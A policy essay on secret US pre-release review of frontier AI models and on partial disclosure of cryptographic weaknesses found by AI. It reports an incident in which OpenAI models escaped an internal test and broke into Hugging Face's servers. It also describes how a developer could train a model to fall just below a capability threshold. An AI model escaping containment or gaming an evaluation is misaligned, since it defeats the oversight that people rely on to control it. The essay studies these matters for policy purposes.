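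CAISI resumed publishing within weeks, with assessments of the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and later GLM-5.3. These results are the easiest to justify publishing, but they also help American companies compete the most, and outsiders can't tell which of these was the reason for publishing them. The reports include scores for some American models for comparison. But a hospital that wants to know what attackers may be able to do next year needs information about the most capable models, and most of those are American.

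### The unpublished framework

The government finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Executives from a larger group of companies reviewed it in Washington the next day, and Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. An official acknowledged to reporters that the framework was unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Fortune (2026) noted that much of the industry knew no more than the public about the threshold, the models and the partners.

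Journalists soon reported some of the contents, which Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) summarises. By these accounts, the framework excludes open models and covers closed-source models that are advanced enough to threaten national security, but it doesn't clearly define what counts as advanced or as a threat. During the 30-day review, the model is kept in a high-security environment that logs every access, and even the company's employees face restrictions on using it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part.

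If the framework does exclude open-weight models, it misses the models that spread most widely. The practical excuse is that the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers are very unlikely to submit them to the NSA. But the exclusion also gives American companies a reason to release their weights to avoid the delay, which a security review should not encourage.

These details would help people judge whether the government has designed its review sensibly, and none of them would help anyone attack a computer. That is a reason for the government to publish them itself instead of leaving anonymous sources to disclose them.

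### The lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four federal agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. It sued them on 1 September. The request covered the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, the way officials choose trusted partners and the scheme's legal basis. It expressly excluded the classified benchmarks and thresholds. Protect Democracy also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies share newly found software flaws.

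People whose businesses depend on frontier models supported the suit. *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026) describes the effect on Legion LegalTech, the small company he runs, which makes software for litigators. On 12 June its engineers lost access to Fable 5 in the middle of four large projects, with no warning, no explanation and no way to ask for it back. The capability that reportedly worried the government remained available in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The company went eighteen days without its best model, and has since had to consider moving engineers from its product to backup systems. Whether that would be prudent or wasteful depends on what might trigger another suspension. Legion's other developers live in Canada, and the June directive treated them like nationals of a hostile state, so the company doesn't know whom it can safely hire.

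Chavez (2026), in *Declaration of Tom Chavez*, wrote as an investor who has built data companies under strict European and American privacy laws. Because anyone could read those laws, businesses grew up to help other companies comply with them, which they couldn't have done if the rules had been secret.

The memorandum argues that California's legislature had to vote on its own AI standards without seeing the federal ones. Josh Becker, a state senator for part of Silicon Valley, supported the motion in *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (2026).

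An export control caused Legion's losses in June, so publishing the framework would not have prevented them. Rothrock's narrower complaint is that customers can't find out whether a reviewed model is less likely to be suddenly suspended than an unreviewed one. This is harder to answer, because disclosing that procedural information would not help an attacker.

The government at first seemed willing to cooperate. In mid-September it produced 132 pages of records, which the AI critic Gary Marcus covered in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), subtitled "Very partly". Protect Democracy narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government that month. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White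 House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) examined the 30 October letter and the accompanying index, which describes each withheld record without revealing it.

| Withheld record | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cyber information, internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation, including legal advice |
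| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the same law, commercial confidentiality |

The national security claim is surprising because that exemption protects only properly classified information, and a White House official had called the framework unclassified in August. Officials may have classified it later, which American rules allow in limited circumstances, or the White House official may have been wrong. If it was already classified when the companies reviewed it, everyone present should have had a security clearance.

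The claim of internal deliberation is also open to challenge. The Supreme Court has held since 1975 that this exemption protects advice given before a decision but not the final rules an agency applies, and the framework was finished and in use. The government's second argument is a separate privilege for communications with the president, which can cover finished documents. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims by early November.

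The second row of the table shows that Protect Democracy asked for records of the legal authority behind the framework and GOLD EAGLE, and the government pointed to a draft executive order. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't by itself give them power over private companies. Agencies would need that power to stop releases, though not to run a voluntary framework.

### Reports of rejected models

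That difference became more important on 6 December, when VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slowed them. The administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and could not establish why officials kept it quiet, but praised their handling of AI's threat to encryption as smart and proactive.

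The report doesn't name the models, the people who described them or the law that officials relied on, and "rejected" could mean anything from a formal ban to a request for another month of tests. Two days later, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA disputed part of the story, denying that it had asked companies to pause research into encryption.

Still, officials had been open about their ambitions. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in August the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models but wouldn't name the companies taking part. If VandeHei is right about the rejections, their legal basis can't be the order's section on frontier models, which disclaims any power to license. Officials must have used another law, such as export controls, or the developers must have agreed. A company that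 remembered June might well agree. The government could settle the question by publishing how many models it has held back and under what authority, which wouldn't help anyone hack.

### Reasons for secrecy

The administration's stated reasons are in its October letter, which warns of "grave damage to national security" and says that the partner lists come from confidential customer lists. Its defenders have made a broader case, most clearly in an August column in Semafor. The column concedes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars in secret, and that secrecy doesn't inspire confidence. But it argues that the government has nothing to conceal, that "there isn't a ball to hide yet", because nobody fully understands how large language models work or can certify one as safe. It says AI testing is roughly where aviation was in the 1920s, before decades of accidents, research and regulation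 made flying safe. On this view, the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming, for both attack and defence, which is useful only if rivals don't know about it.

The argument for secrecy has merit. If an unreleased model can break into a type of equipment that the armed forces rely on, the NSA needs those 30 days to fix the equipment, and a public announcement would waste them. The exact tasks in the test could also reveal which systems the agency worries about, or which foreign ones it would like to break into. Publishing too early carries another risk, because a published test can look like a seal of approval, and officials may find it hard to replace a crude first version once companies have built their procedures around it.

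Confidentiality also helps keep developers in a voluntary scheme. They hand over their most valuable product before its release, and they may stop if the terms, the scores or the names of their customers are published. The list of partners with access is sensitive too, because thieves could use it to choose targets. If each of 100 partners had an independent 1% chance a year of a spy or criminal taking over its access, the chance of at least one such loss in a year would be about 63%.

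The defenders' arguments fit some layers much better than others. A head start depends on keeping the results secret until the government has used them, not on keeping the procedure secret. And if there really is nothing to hide, it is hard to see how releasing seven pages could do grave damage. The column appeared before the October letter and its writer doesn't speak for the government, so nobody has contradicted themselves, but the two defences can't both apply to the same document.

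### Errors, incumbents and appeals

Critics worry first that a secret test will make mistakes nobody can find. Suppose the NSA tests 100 models, ten of which are dangerous. Its test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others, which would be good accuracy for such a new science. It then flags nine dangerous models and nine harmless ones, so half of its designations are wrong, and it misses one dangerous model. The developers of the nine harmless models can't show that the test was wrong without seeing some of it, and outsiders don't know that it missed a dangerous model.

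The way AI companies handled a serious accident in July shows what openness can add. OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. Protect Democracy points out in its complaint that researchers now working on this failure can't tell whether the government's review checks for it. They may be duplicating the government's work, or everyone may be assuming somebody else has covered it.

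The second objection is that secret rules harm competition. Only the companies already involved know the rules, so they can design their next model around the 30-day review, while a newcomer learns of it late. Chavez argues that secret rules therefore favour incumbents in a way that published regulation never does. That goes too far, since large firms also cope better with long published rulebooks, but a small firm can at least hire a lawyer to read one. Rothrock describes the same problem among customers, who don't know whether their competitors are on the access list and have no way to apply.

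Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to rule out. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of playing companies off against each other and of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. If officials had applied neutral criteria, they could refute the charge by publishing them. Rothrock makes the same point in milder terms, and allows that the withheld records might show even-handed decisions.

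Senator Kirsten Gillibrand went further in a letter reported by Fortune (2026), joining other Senate Democrats in blaming unclear rules for driving American companies to Chinese AI. This is the weakest of the criticisms, because Chinese models are much cheaper to run, and that alone could explain most of the switch.

Finally, there is no visible way to appeal. A developer can't argue that its model falls below a threshold it hasn't seen, a customer can't ask to join a list with unknown criteria, and Congress can't correct a scheme it hasn't read. Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and the right asked the White House in September to release the framework. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they stressed that legislators were trying to write rules for frontier AI. Allied governments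 have the same difficulty. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with them, which matters in practice to Britain's AISI because it depends on early access.

### Criteria, and the example of software flaws

Keeping the criteria secret protects very little, because the order already discloses that the test concerns hacking, and every capable state knows roughly what a good hacker does. The US government publishes its criteria for a more delicate decision, whether an agency that finds a flaw unknown to the vendor should report it or keep it for spying. Officials from about ten departments and agencies make this decision through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for which the NSA acts as secretariat.

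The government used to keep those rules secret too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act in 2014 and got a redacted copy the following year. In November 2017 the White House published a full set of rules. Under these rules, officials consider how widely people use the affected product, how much harm an attacker could do with the flaw, how likely others are to find it, whether users would install a patch, and how useful the flaw is for intelligence. Most of these factors are capability properties. If the government keeps a flaw secret, officials normally reconsider that decision every year.

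The decisions stay secret because announcing that the government had kept a flaw in a particular program would prompt others to search for it. In the first public count, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year, ten of which it had considered before, but did not report how many it kept. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether it discloses most of the flaws it considers or keeps most of them. Published criteria let people object to a bad rule, but they don't reveal whether officials are applying a good rule badly, so the process also needs inspectors with security clearances.

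Criteria for frontier models could follow the same pattern. Officials could disclose that they assess whether a model finds unknown flaws in widely used software, whether it can turn them into a complete attack on a defended network, how much human help it needs, and how much an attempt costs. They could keep any interest in particular equipment in a classified annex.

### Thresholds, and the European rule

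The European Union's AI Act sets a public threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, while training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

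A developer can therefore work out before training begins whether its model will cross the threshold. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing it or learning that it will, and may argue that the model is less dangerous than its size suggests. The Commission can also designate smaller models on published grounds such as benchmark results and number of users. A developer can later ask for a reassessment, and the Commission publishes a list of the designated models. The American framework has no known counterpart to these steps.

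But compute is a poor measure of danger. It doesn't distinguish a model that is good at hacking from one that is good at poetry, and any threshold goes out of date as the compute needed for a given capability falls. If it falls threefold each year, the slowest rate Barnett cites, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today will need about 4 × 10²³ in three years, and the presumption will no longer cover it. The NSA's approach of testing what a model can do measures danger more directly.

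Officials have some reason to keep an exact capability threshold secret. If it is published, a developer could train its model to score just below it, a risk that mostly doesn't arise with compute thresholds. For example, if the threshold is 60% and a developer's own tests suggest that its model would score 62%, a little extra training to make the model worse at a few hacking tasks might lower the score to 59%. That would spare the company a month's delay but leave nearly all of the danger. An exact threshold might also reveal how strong an attack the NSA thinks American networks can withstand.

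The US government has much less reason to withhold a description of its test than the test itself. A statement such as "a model is covered if it can carry out, unaided, an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours" would let a start-up see whether its model is close to the threshold. Britain's AISI already describes its own simulated attacks in these terms. Developers close to the threshold would still need an answer about their particular model, which the framework is supposed to provide.

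### Test items, results and independent assessors

Secrecy is plainly justified for the test items themselves, because developers who saw them could train models to the test, and because a realistic hacking task may contain a working attack. Outside government, only qualified testers who can check the items need to see them.

The results need more careful handling. The developer should always get its own results, so that it knows how closely to guard the model. The order lets officials withhold them, which makes sense only if the score would reveal something classified. Giving the developer a verdict without the score would usually avoid that. The public can wait until the model is released, since earlier news of its abilities would spur rivals and attract thieves. The government could then publish whether the model was covered and its broad level of ability. If the government holds a model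 back permanently, it could still include that model in an annual count.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch an error. To fix this without publishing the test, it proposes that the Defense Department appoint third-party assessors from its federally funded research and development centres. These are independent organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and they take no money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

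In the example of 100 models, suppose such an assessor repeats the test on the 18 that the NSA flagged, with the same accuracy but independent errors, and officials designate a model only if both agree. The wrong designations fall from nine to about one. But the assessor also clears one of the nine dangerous models, so two escape designation instead of one. Officials would do better to treat a disagreement as a reason for more testing than to give the assessor a veto.

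The benefit of a second assessor depends on its errors being independent of the NSA's. If the assessor uses the NSA's tasks and shares its idea of what makes an attack dangerous, the two will tend to make the same mistakes. The proposed centres are independent of the developers, but they depend on defence funding, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. During the missile gap, RAND depended on the Air Force and tested its conclusions against the wrong range of figures. An assessor should therefore write at least some of its own tasks and report its disagreements to someone other than the NSA, such as the congressional intelligence committees. With those additions, the proposal looks like the best available remedy for secret errors, though it would cause some delay.

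### The access list

The federation also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function an organisation performs. This would fix the most damaging part of the secrecy with very little downside. The criteria might admit operators of water systems above a certain size and maintainers of widely used security software, provided they can keep access to the model secure. Applicants could then see whether they qualified, and those rejected could ask why.

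The government can publish the criteria for who may apply without naming the partners. A full list would help thieves and show attackers which hospitals and banks had not had the chance to search their own systems first. The government could instead give the number of partners in each sector, using categories large enough to hide individual members. It could also let partners identify themselves, as some in Anthropic's Project Glasswing have done. Customer lists belong to the developers, so officials should ask for the developers' consent before naming anyone.

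## Announcing that a weakness exists while withholding how it works

In an existence-only announcement, officials tell the public that a danger exists and how to guard against it, but keep the method secret. This gives them an option between publishing a dangerous finding in full and hiding it. Police make this kind of announcement when they advise a neighbourhood to replace a certain kind of lock without explaining how burglars open it.

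An announcement that a weakness exists should get defenders to act and let the public judge how serious the danger is, without saving attackers much effort. These aims conflict because defenders act faster when they know which systems are weak and how soon an attack could come, and attackers want the same information. In December 2026, the US government and two AI companies announced weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet while withholding how they worked.

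### The mathematics at risk

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, and lets anyone check who signed a message. Most of it relies on the difficulty of one of two problems. For RSA, the problem is factoring very large numbers. For elliptic-curve cryptography, it is the discrete logarithm problem, in which an attacker knows two points on a curve and has to work out how many steps separate them. On a 256-bit curve such as the widely used P-256, the best published attack takes about 2¹²⁸ operations, so cryptographers say the curve has 128 bits of security.

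A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so NIST has issued post-quantum standards to replace the cryptography that relies on them. The main ones, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Signatures are especially slow to replace. The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) pointed out in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that signatures are secure only once a system no longer trusts any vulnerable key.

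### From private reports to a joint statement

VandeHei reports that in the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began privately telling the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The general idea was public by 9 September, when Pimpale (2026) argued in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might break public-key encryption.

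The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). On 30 November, The Information had reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using AI on problems that might break cryptography. Chen feared that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to a passage quoted in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026).

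Anthropic published papers on lattices that same day, which confused matters, because they had nothing to do with the secret findings.

On 2 December the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems in use. It also issued a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Eight technology companies backed the move that day. On 3 December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had learned of the discovery through classified channels, confirmed that it was new and valid.

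Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the discoverers on 5 December, in a joint statement on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026). They wrote that they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when".

Accounts of the pause still conflict. VandeHei attributed the request to the Trump administration and could not establish whether every company complied. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, cited a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had already shut down some of the research and proposed rules for the rest. Two days later, according to Barrett, the NSA disputed the reports of a request. In their statement, the companies defend their testing and do not mention a pause.

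### What the companies disclosed

The joint statement is five paragraphs long.

| Subject | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| The weaknesses | They exist, and lie in the underlying mathematics | Which algorithms have them |
| The discovery | Researchers at each company made it separately, in "recent months", while testing unreleased models | The methods and the exact timing |
| The danger | It isn't an immediate threat to the public, and NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected | How much computing power an attack needs |
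| The remedy | Move to the post-quantum standards, as both companies plan to do by mid-2027, with critical systems earlier | Whether and when the method will become public |

Administrators can use some of this information. If the weakness is in the mathematics, they have to replace the algorithm because no software patch will remove it. The separate discoveries suggest that other laboratories could find the same weakness.

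The strength of that sign depends on how likely the coincidence was. Suppose each company had six months to find the weakness. If a leading laboratory makes such a discovery at a rate of 0.06 a year, RAND's old figure for the rediscovery of software flaws, the chance that both would succeed is about 0.09%. At a rate of one a year, the chance is about 15%. The coincidence is therefore much easier to explain if any laboratory with similar models could make the discovery. The coincidence would be weaker evidence of this if the two companies had picked up hints from each other.

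The exact dates would make this estimate more precise by showing how far apart the two discoveries were. But they would also help rivals work out how strong a model must be to make the discovery, since rivals know roughly what models each company had at the time. That would be a good reason to withhold the dates, though the companies gave no reason for doing so.

Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic's cryptography statement says, and doesn't* (2026) criticized the statement for identifying the discoverers but revealing almost nothing about the discovery. In principle, the companies could have proved their claim without revealing the method. An outside cryptographer would create a new key, and the companies would forge a signature that anyone could check against it. But the forgery would reveal which algorithm had failed, and if attacking a full-sized key still takes too much computing power,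 the companies could only demonstrate the attack on a shorter one.

A more practical option is for independent experts to examine the finding in confidence and publish a judgement on its severity. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that Anthropic had shown its lattice papers to outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, before publication.

### How outsiders filled in the missing name

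In its guidance, the NSA told operators to look for algorithms missing from its approved lists, such as elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521 (both larger than P-256). It accepted P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that couldn't yet move to post-quantum cryptography.

Valsorda compared these lists the same day and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum method would be a significant threat only if quantum computers had also improved greatly, and the notices mentioned no such progress.

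The inference is plausible but not conclusive. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi objected that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its own list a decade earlier, so the curve's absence was weak evidence of a new attack, as int08h noted. Matishak and Martin pointed out that the guidance doesn't describe any of the listed algorithms as broken.

More hints followed within a day. The security writer Bruce Schneier said he had heard from "a reliable source" that P-256 was broken. Google's Chrome team announced that the browser would stop trusting P-256 keys held by certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites, from 15 March 2027. By 5 December the rumours had gone from vague to specific, according to *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026).

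Even some experts among the defenders read the notices differently. In the essay *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, the cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) took the NSA's warning to be about quantum computers. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and had received a private briefing, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

Attackers who read Valsorda's post therefore had a good idea where to look, while many defenders still didn't know what to replace, which is close to the worst outcome for an announcement that withholds how a weakness works.

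### Would a list of unaffected systems have been safer?

Defenders can use a list of unaffected systems to choose a replacement, but attackers can also use it to work out which system is weak. Suppose five families of algorithm are in wide use, one of them is weak, and an attacker investigates them one at a time in random order. Without a list, the attacker needs three tries on average to reach the weak one. A list that rules out three of the five cuts this to 1.5 tries, and a list that rules out four reveals the weak one. Real attackers start with the most likely target, so a list saves them less than this.

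Complete silence isn't safe either. Before the announcement, a rumour had already spread that Anthropic had broken a major cipher such as RSA, and nobody had a reason to upgrade quickly. The best compromise is to say only what is safe to switch to, as the companies' statement does by clearing only the post-quantum standards. The NSA's list of stopgaps revealed more, but operators who can't upgrade their equipment this year need to know what to use in the meantime. The agency could have sent them the list privately, but with so many contractors it would probably have leaked.

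Once outsiders had inferred the family, officials had less to gain from refusing to name it. Confirming it would still have removed some doubt for attackers deciding whether to invest in the search. But it would also have spared companies that use RSA from treating their systems as an emergency, so the case for confirming it grew stronger each day.

Rivals still learned from the companies' more careful statement that AI models had found a real weakness, that it was mathematical and unrelated to lattices, and that two teams had succeeded separately. This is an attention hazard, because a foreign laboratory that had been reluctant to use a month's computing power on the problem now has much better reason to try.

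### Urgent, but not an immediate threat

The official notices seemed to disagree about how serious the danger was.

| Source | Main audience | Urgency |
|---|---|---|
| NSA advisory | Operators of classified and military networks | "immediately accelerate" the move |
| Joint statement by three US agencies | The public | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" |
| Britain's NCSC | Organisations and journalists | "urgent action", but "no immediate threat" |
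| Anthropic and OpenAI | The public | Not "an immediate threat to the public" |

In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly. These positions are compatible because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them when a method becomes available. This puts messages that must stay secret for years at risk, but not a password that expires next month. If messages must stay secret for ten years and the sender takes three years to change systems, those sent just before the change will be exposed if a practical attack arrives within 13 years.

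Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, explained the danger better than the American notices did. Whitehouse expected the attack to remain "the domain of national security", not a tool for criminals, and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that Britain kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems have until the end of 2030. But the NCSC put the words ["urgent action"](NCSC)

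 in the headline of its own notice, so readers who saw only one of the two got half the message.

None of the notices stated how much work an attack takes, so outsiders could not judge the scale of the problem. Cryptographers call an algorithm broken if any attack takes less work than expected, even if nobody could carry it out. For a 128-bit system, attacks of 2¹⁰⁰ and 2⁸⁰ steps would both count as breaks, but at a billion billion steps a second, the first would take about 40,000 years and the second only two weeks. Officials could have given a range, such as "beyond any criminal group, but possibly within reach of a large state", without describing the method.

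Investors had to guess too. *Prince* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bitcoin hit a two-year low after the warning. Bitcoin owners prove their ownership with signatures on a 256-bit elliptic curve, and no company can update everyone's wallet for them. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) notes that four wallets inactive since the network's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer, more secure addresses within hours. Other news may have contributed to the price drop. But any partial announcement gives the people who know the rest an advantage in the market, so officials should restrict trading by those they brief.

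The Financial Times then reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a version of RSA common in online finance. This was useful to banks, particularly after Prince's broader warning, but it came from the press rather than from an official who could be held accountable for it. It also helped attackers narrow their search. If officials expect a reassuring fact like this to leak within days, they should consider announcing it themselves, so that defenders at least know it is reliable.

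### HAWK, an attack published in full

Five months earlier, Anthropic had published a different cryptographic attack in full. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), posted on 28 July, describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Halving the strength of a 128-bit key to 64 bits divides the attacker's work by 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion.

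HAWK was a candidate in NIST's search for post-quantum standards. Claude completed the research in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. No production system used HAWK, so publishing the research exposed nobody, and HAWK's designers could withdraw it.

Publication also let outsiders check the result. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone with the code can confirm that it recovers keys and signs messages. Green also thought the timing was ideal because the world is still choosing its new algorithms and can easily discard the weak ones (quoted in Willison, 2026).

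### A rule for choosing between them

The two cases suggest publishing the method if no deployed system uses the weak algorithm, and otherwise announcing only that the weakness exists. This rule gives the right answer for HAWK and the December findings, but two other results from Anthropic show that it is too strict.

In the same July post, Anthropic published a faster attack on a seven-round version of AES-128. AES is the most widely used cipher of its kind, so the rule would have kept the method secret. But the attack doesn't threaten real systems, which run AES-128 with ten rounds.

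The lattice papers of 30 November are a harder test. They concern structured lattices, the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, by Whitehouse's estimate. Anthropic published the papers because the attack has no practical consequences for today's systems; an attacker would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. The company did say that the attack lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Secrecy would have protected nobody, and it would have kept other cryptographers from checking a result about standards that are now being adopted.

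A better rule is that researchers should publish a method if nobody could turn it into a working attack on a deployed system before the system's owners can replace it. The HAWK result meets this rule because no deployed system used HAWK, and the AES and lattice attacks meet it because they are too far from practical use. The December findings do not, because replacement takes years and no outsider can rule out a practical attack in that time.

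Applying this rule requires predicting how an attack will develop, because attacks tend to improve once more people study them. A technique that breaks an unused scheme may also break one in use, so reviewers need to check related schemes before publishing. For example, if a technique that broke HAWK had also broken ML-DSA, HAWK's lack of users would have been a poor reason to publish it.

The rule also needs an end date. A June order gives US agencies until 2035 to complete their migration, although the most important systems must change their key exchange by 2030 and their signatures by 2031. If other laboratories make the discovery at a rate of one a year, the chance that it stays secret for four years is e⁻⁴, or less than 2%. Anthropic and OpenAI should therefore commit to a review date soon after their own migration in 2027, instead of waiting for the slowest agency.

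### Careful disclosure or a pause in research

Keeping a method secret doesn't settle whether companies should keep looking for others. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that they should. Shafi Goldwasser, a professor at MIT, won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells software for computing on encrypted data. Such software generally relies on lattices, so the company benefits if customers trust them.

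Goldwasser supports confidential disclosure when a discovery threatens deployed systems and defenders need time. But she distinguishes being cautious about publishing discoveries from slowing down discovery. People trust a cryptographic system because it has survived serious attempts to break it. No one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If American companies stop looking, an adversary may find the same weakness and keep it secret.

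The first argument for a pause is that nobody can steal an attack that doesn't exist. VandeHei reported that US intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and build on it. The companies are responsible for their own security. Finding a new attack with AI also takes days or weeks, while defenders need years to respond.

Whether researchers should look for weaknesses or pause that work depends partly on what defenders would do without a warning. Suppose a rival will find a weakness in four years, and defenders need three years to replace the system once they start. If defenders start only when an attack appears, a pause leaves them exposed for three years. If researchers find the weakness now and warn them, defenders finish replacing the system a year before the rival finds it. Even if a thief steals the method after one year, defenders are exposed for only two years,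 so research is still better than a pause.

Now suppose defenders are already on course to finish in five years. A pause leaves them exposed for one year. Research still leaves them exposed for two years if a thief gets the method and for none otherwise, so a pause is better if the chance of theft is above 50%. Governments had set migration deadlines before December, but Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own plans forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, so at least some defenders were evidently moving more slowly than they could.

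Since the warning, finding further attacks on the old algorithms has become less valuable, because defenders already know they have to move and each new attack could be stolen. Testing the replacements is as valuable as ever, because defenders could spend years moving to a standard that turns out to be weak. Valsorda therefore took some comfort from the lattice papers, which showed that AI companies were attacking the new standards and had found no practical attacks. Chen's reported instruction also covered lattice problems, so it would stop some of the most useful research.

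The small team the NSA reportedly wanted could keep that research going, but the agency would then help decide what everyone else learns. Its silence is hard to trust because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the agency had known of the weakness for a decade and spoke up only because AI could now find it. Wang is speculating, and Whitehouse called the discovery new, but outsiders can't disprove the suspicion while the details are secret.

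Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers, let them speak publicly, and have NIST speak for it instead of the NSA. NIST sets the civilian standards and doesn't intercept anyone's messages, but it didn't issue its own statement until the evening of 3 December, a day after the NSA's warning (NIST, 2026). A pause would be easier to defend if it covered only the algorithms due for replacement, had a published end date, and left independent cryptographers free to keep testing their replacements.

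## Giving different audiences different amounts of detail

Graded disclosure gives each audience a version of a finding with only the detail it needs to do its job. After the December announcement, a bank wanted to know which systems to replace first, a cryptographer wanted to check the mathematics, and a legislator wanted to know what the replacement would cost. A single text that met all three needs would also have helped attackers. Coordinated disclosure of software flaws is a simple form of graded disclosure, in which the vendor gets one version and everyone else gets another later. The bird flu reviewers of 2012 wanted something similar, but there was no channel for delivering it.

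### Six versions of an imagined finding

Suppose a government laboratory tests an unreleased model and finds that it can take over one make of pump controller, the small computer that runs a water pump. Each attempt costs about $90 and six in ten succeed, so a successful attack costs about $150 on average. About 3,000 water companies use the controller, and its maker needs four months to write and test a fix.

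| Audience | What it gets | What it doesn't get | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | An AI model can break into equipment that many water companies use, and companies should take pump controls off the internet | The make, the method and the model's name | People can judge the danger without learning where to search |
| The controller's maker | The flaw, the input that triggers it and the logs of the attacks | Findings about other makers' products | Only the maker can write the fix |
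| Water companies | The make and version, a temporary protective setting and the expected date of the fix | The flaw itself | They have to find and protect their own machines |
| Independent reviewers | The full record of all ten attempts, on a computer they can't copy from | The names of the water companies | They check whether the six successes were real |
| Legislators | The success rate, the $150, the number of exposed companies and the cost of protecting them | The make and the method | They decide on money and rules |
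| Security agencies | Everything, including access to the model | Nothing | They check the government's own equipment and watch for attacks |

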